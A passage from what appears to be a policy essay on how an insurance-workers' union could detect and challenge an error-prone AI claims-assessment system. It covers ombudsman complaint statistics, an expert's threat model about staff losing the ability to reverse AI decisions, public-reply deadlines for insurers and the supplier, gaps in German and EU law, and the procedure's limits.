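The fall in supervisors' corrections might be good news, because a more accurate system would need fewer of them. The union therefore checks an aggregate figure that its members don't control, the share of complaints that customers win before the public ombudsman. If the AI were making fewer mistakes, that share should fall. Instead, it has risen from 30% to 41% at the three firms and stayed level at the fourth. Had it fallen, the union could have closed the case as a probable false alarm after a few weeks'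 work. This check depends on the ombudsman publishing figures by company. A US bill introduced in November 2025 would create a similar source for job losses. It would have the Department of Labor publish quarterly data on layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI, Broadband Breakfast reports. The value of that data would depend on employers answering honestly, which New York's layoff notices give little reason to expect.

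An expert, paid by the employer as a German works council's would be, now builds a threat model by asking how the problem could spread or become permanent. The expert wants to protect people's ability to change a wrong decision. The insurer threatens that ability by restricting supervisors' authority, and the supplier threatens it by charging extra for every manual review, under a contract none of the handlers had seen. The expert also finds that two of the firms have stopped training new staff to assess claims by hand, so within a few years nobody there may be able to challenge the AI competently. The handlers supplied the first evidence, but it took the expert to find what could make the loss of that ability hard to reverse.

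The union sends its findings to the three insurers, the supplier and the insurance regulator. Each must accept the findings or reject them with evidence within 30 days, and say what it will do. The answers are public. If an insurer gives no adequate answer, a conciliation committee can suspend the rule that head office must approve reversals. The suspension lasts until the dispute ends. If the committee lacked this power, an insurer could reply that it had carefully considered staff concerns and change nothing.

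The last two steps are the furthest from current law. German conciliation can bind one employer, and the two-week reply required by the Platform Work Directive concerns decisions about individuals. Neither applies to a supplier that serves a whole industry. The code of practice covers the company that built the underlying model but doesn't require it to answer people like Marta. A union with enough power to win a sectoral agreement could write much of the procedure into it.

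The procedure would also cost money, and most reports would be dropped along the way, many of them at the pooling stage, when other handlers' figures turned out to be normal. It would not help a graduate whom the insurer never hired, or address a system that nobody on the staff knew existed. It could also fail if the union's leaders had a reason to avoid the subject, so a worker should be able to send her figures to a regulator or an independent researcher instead.
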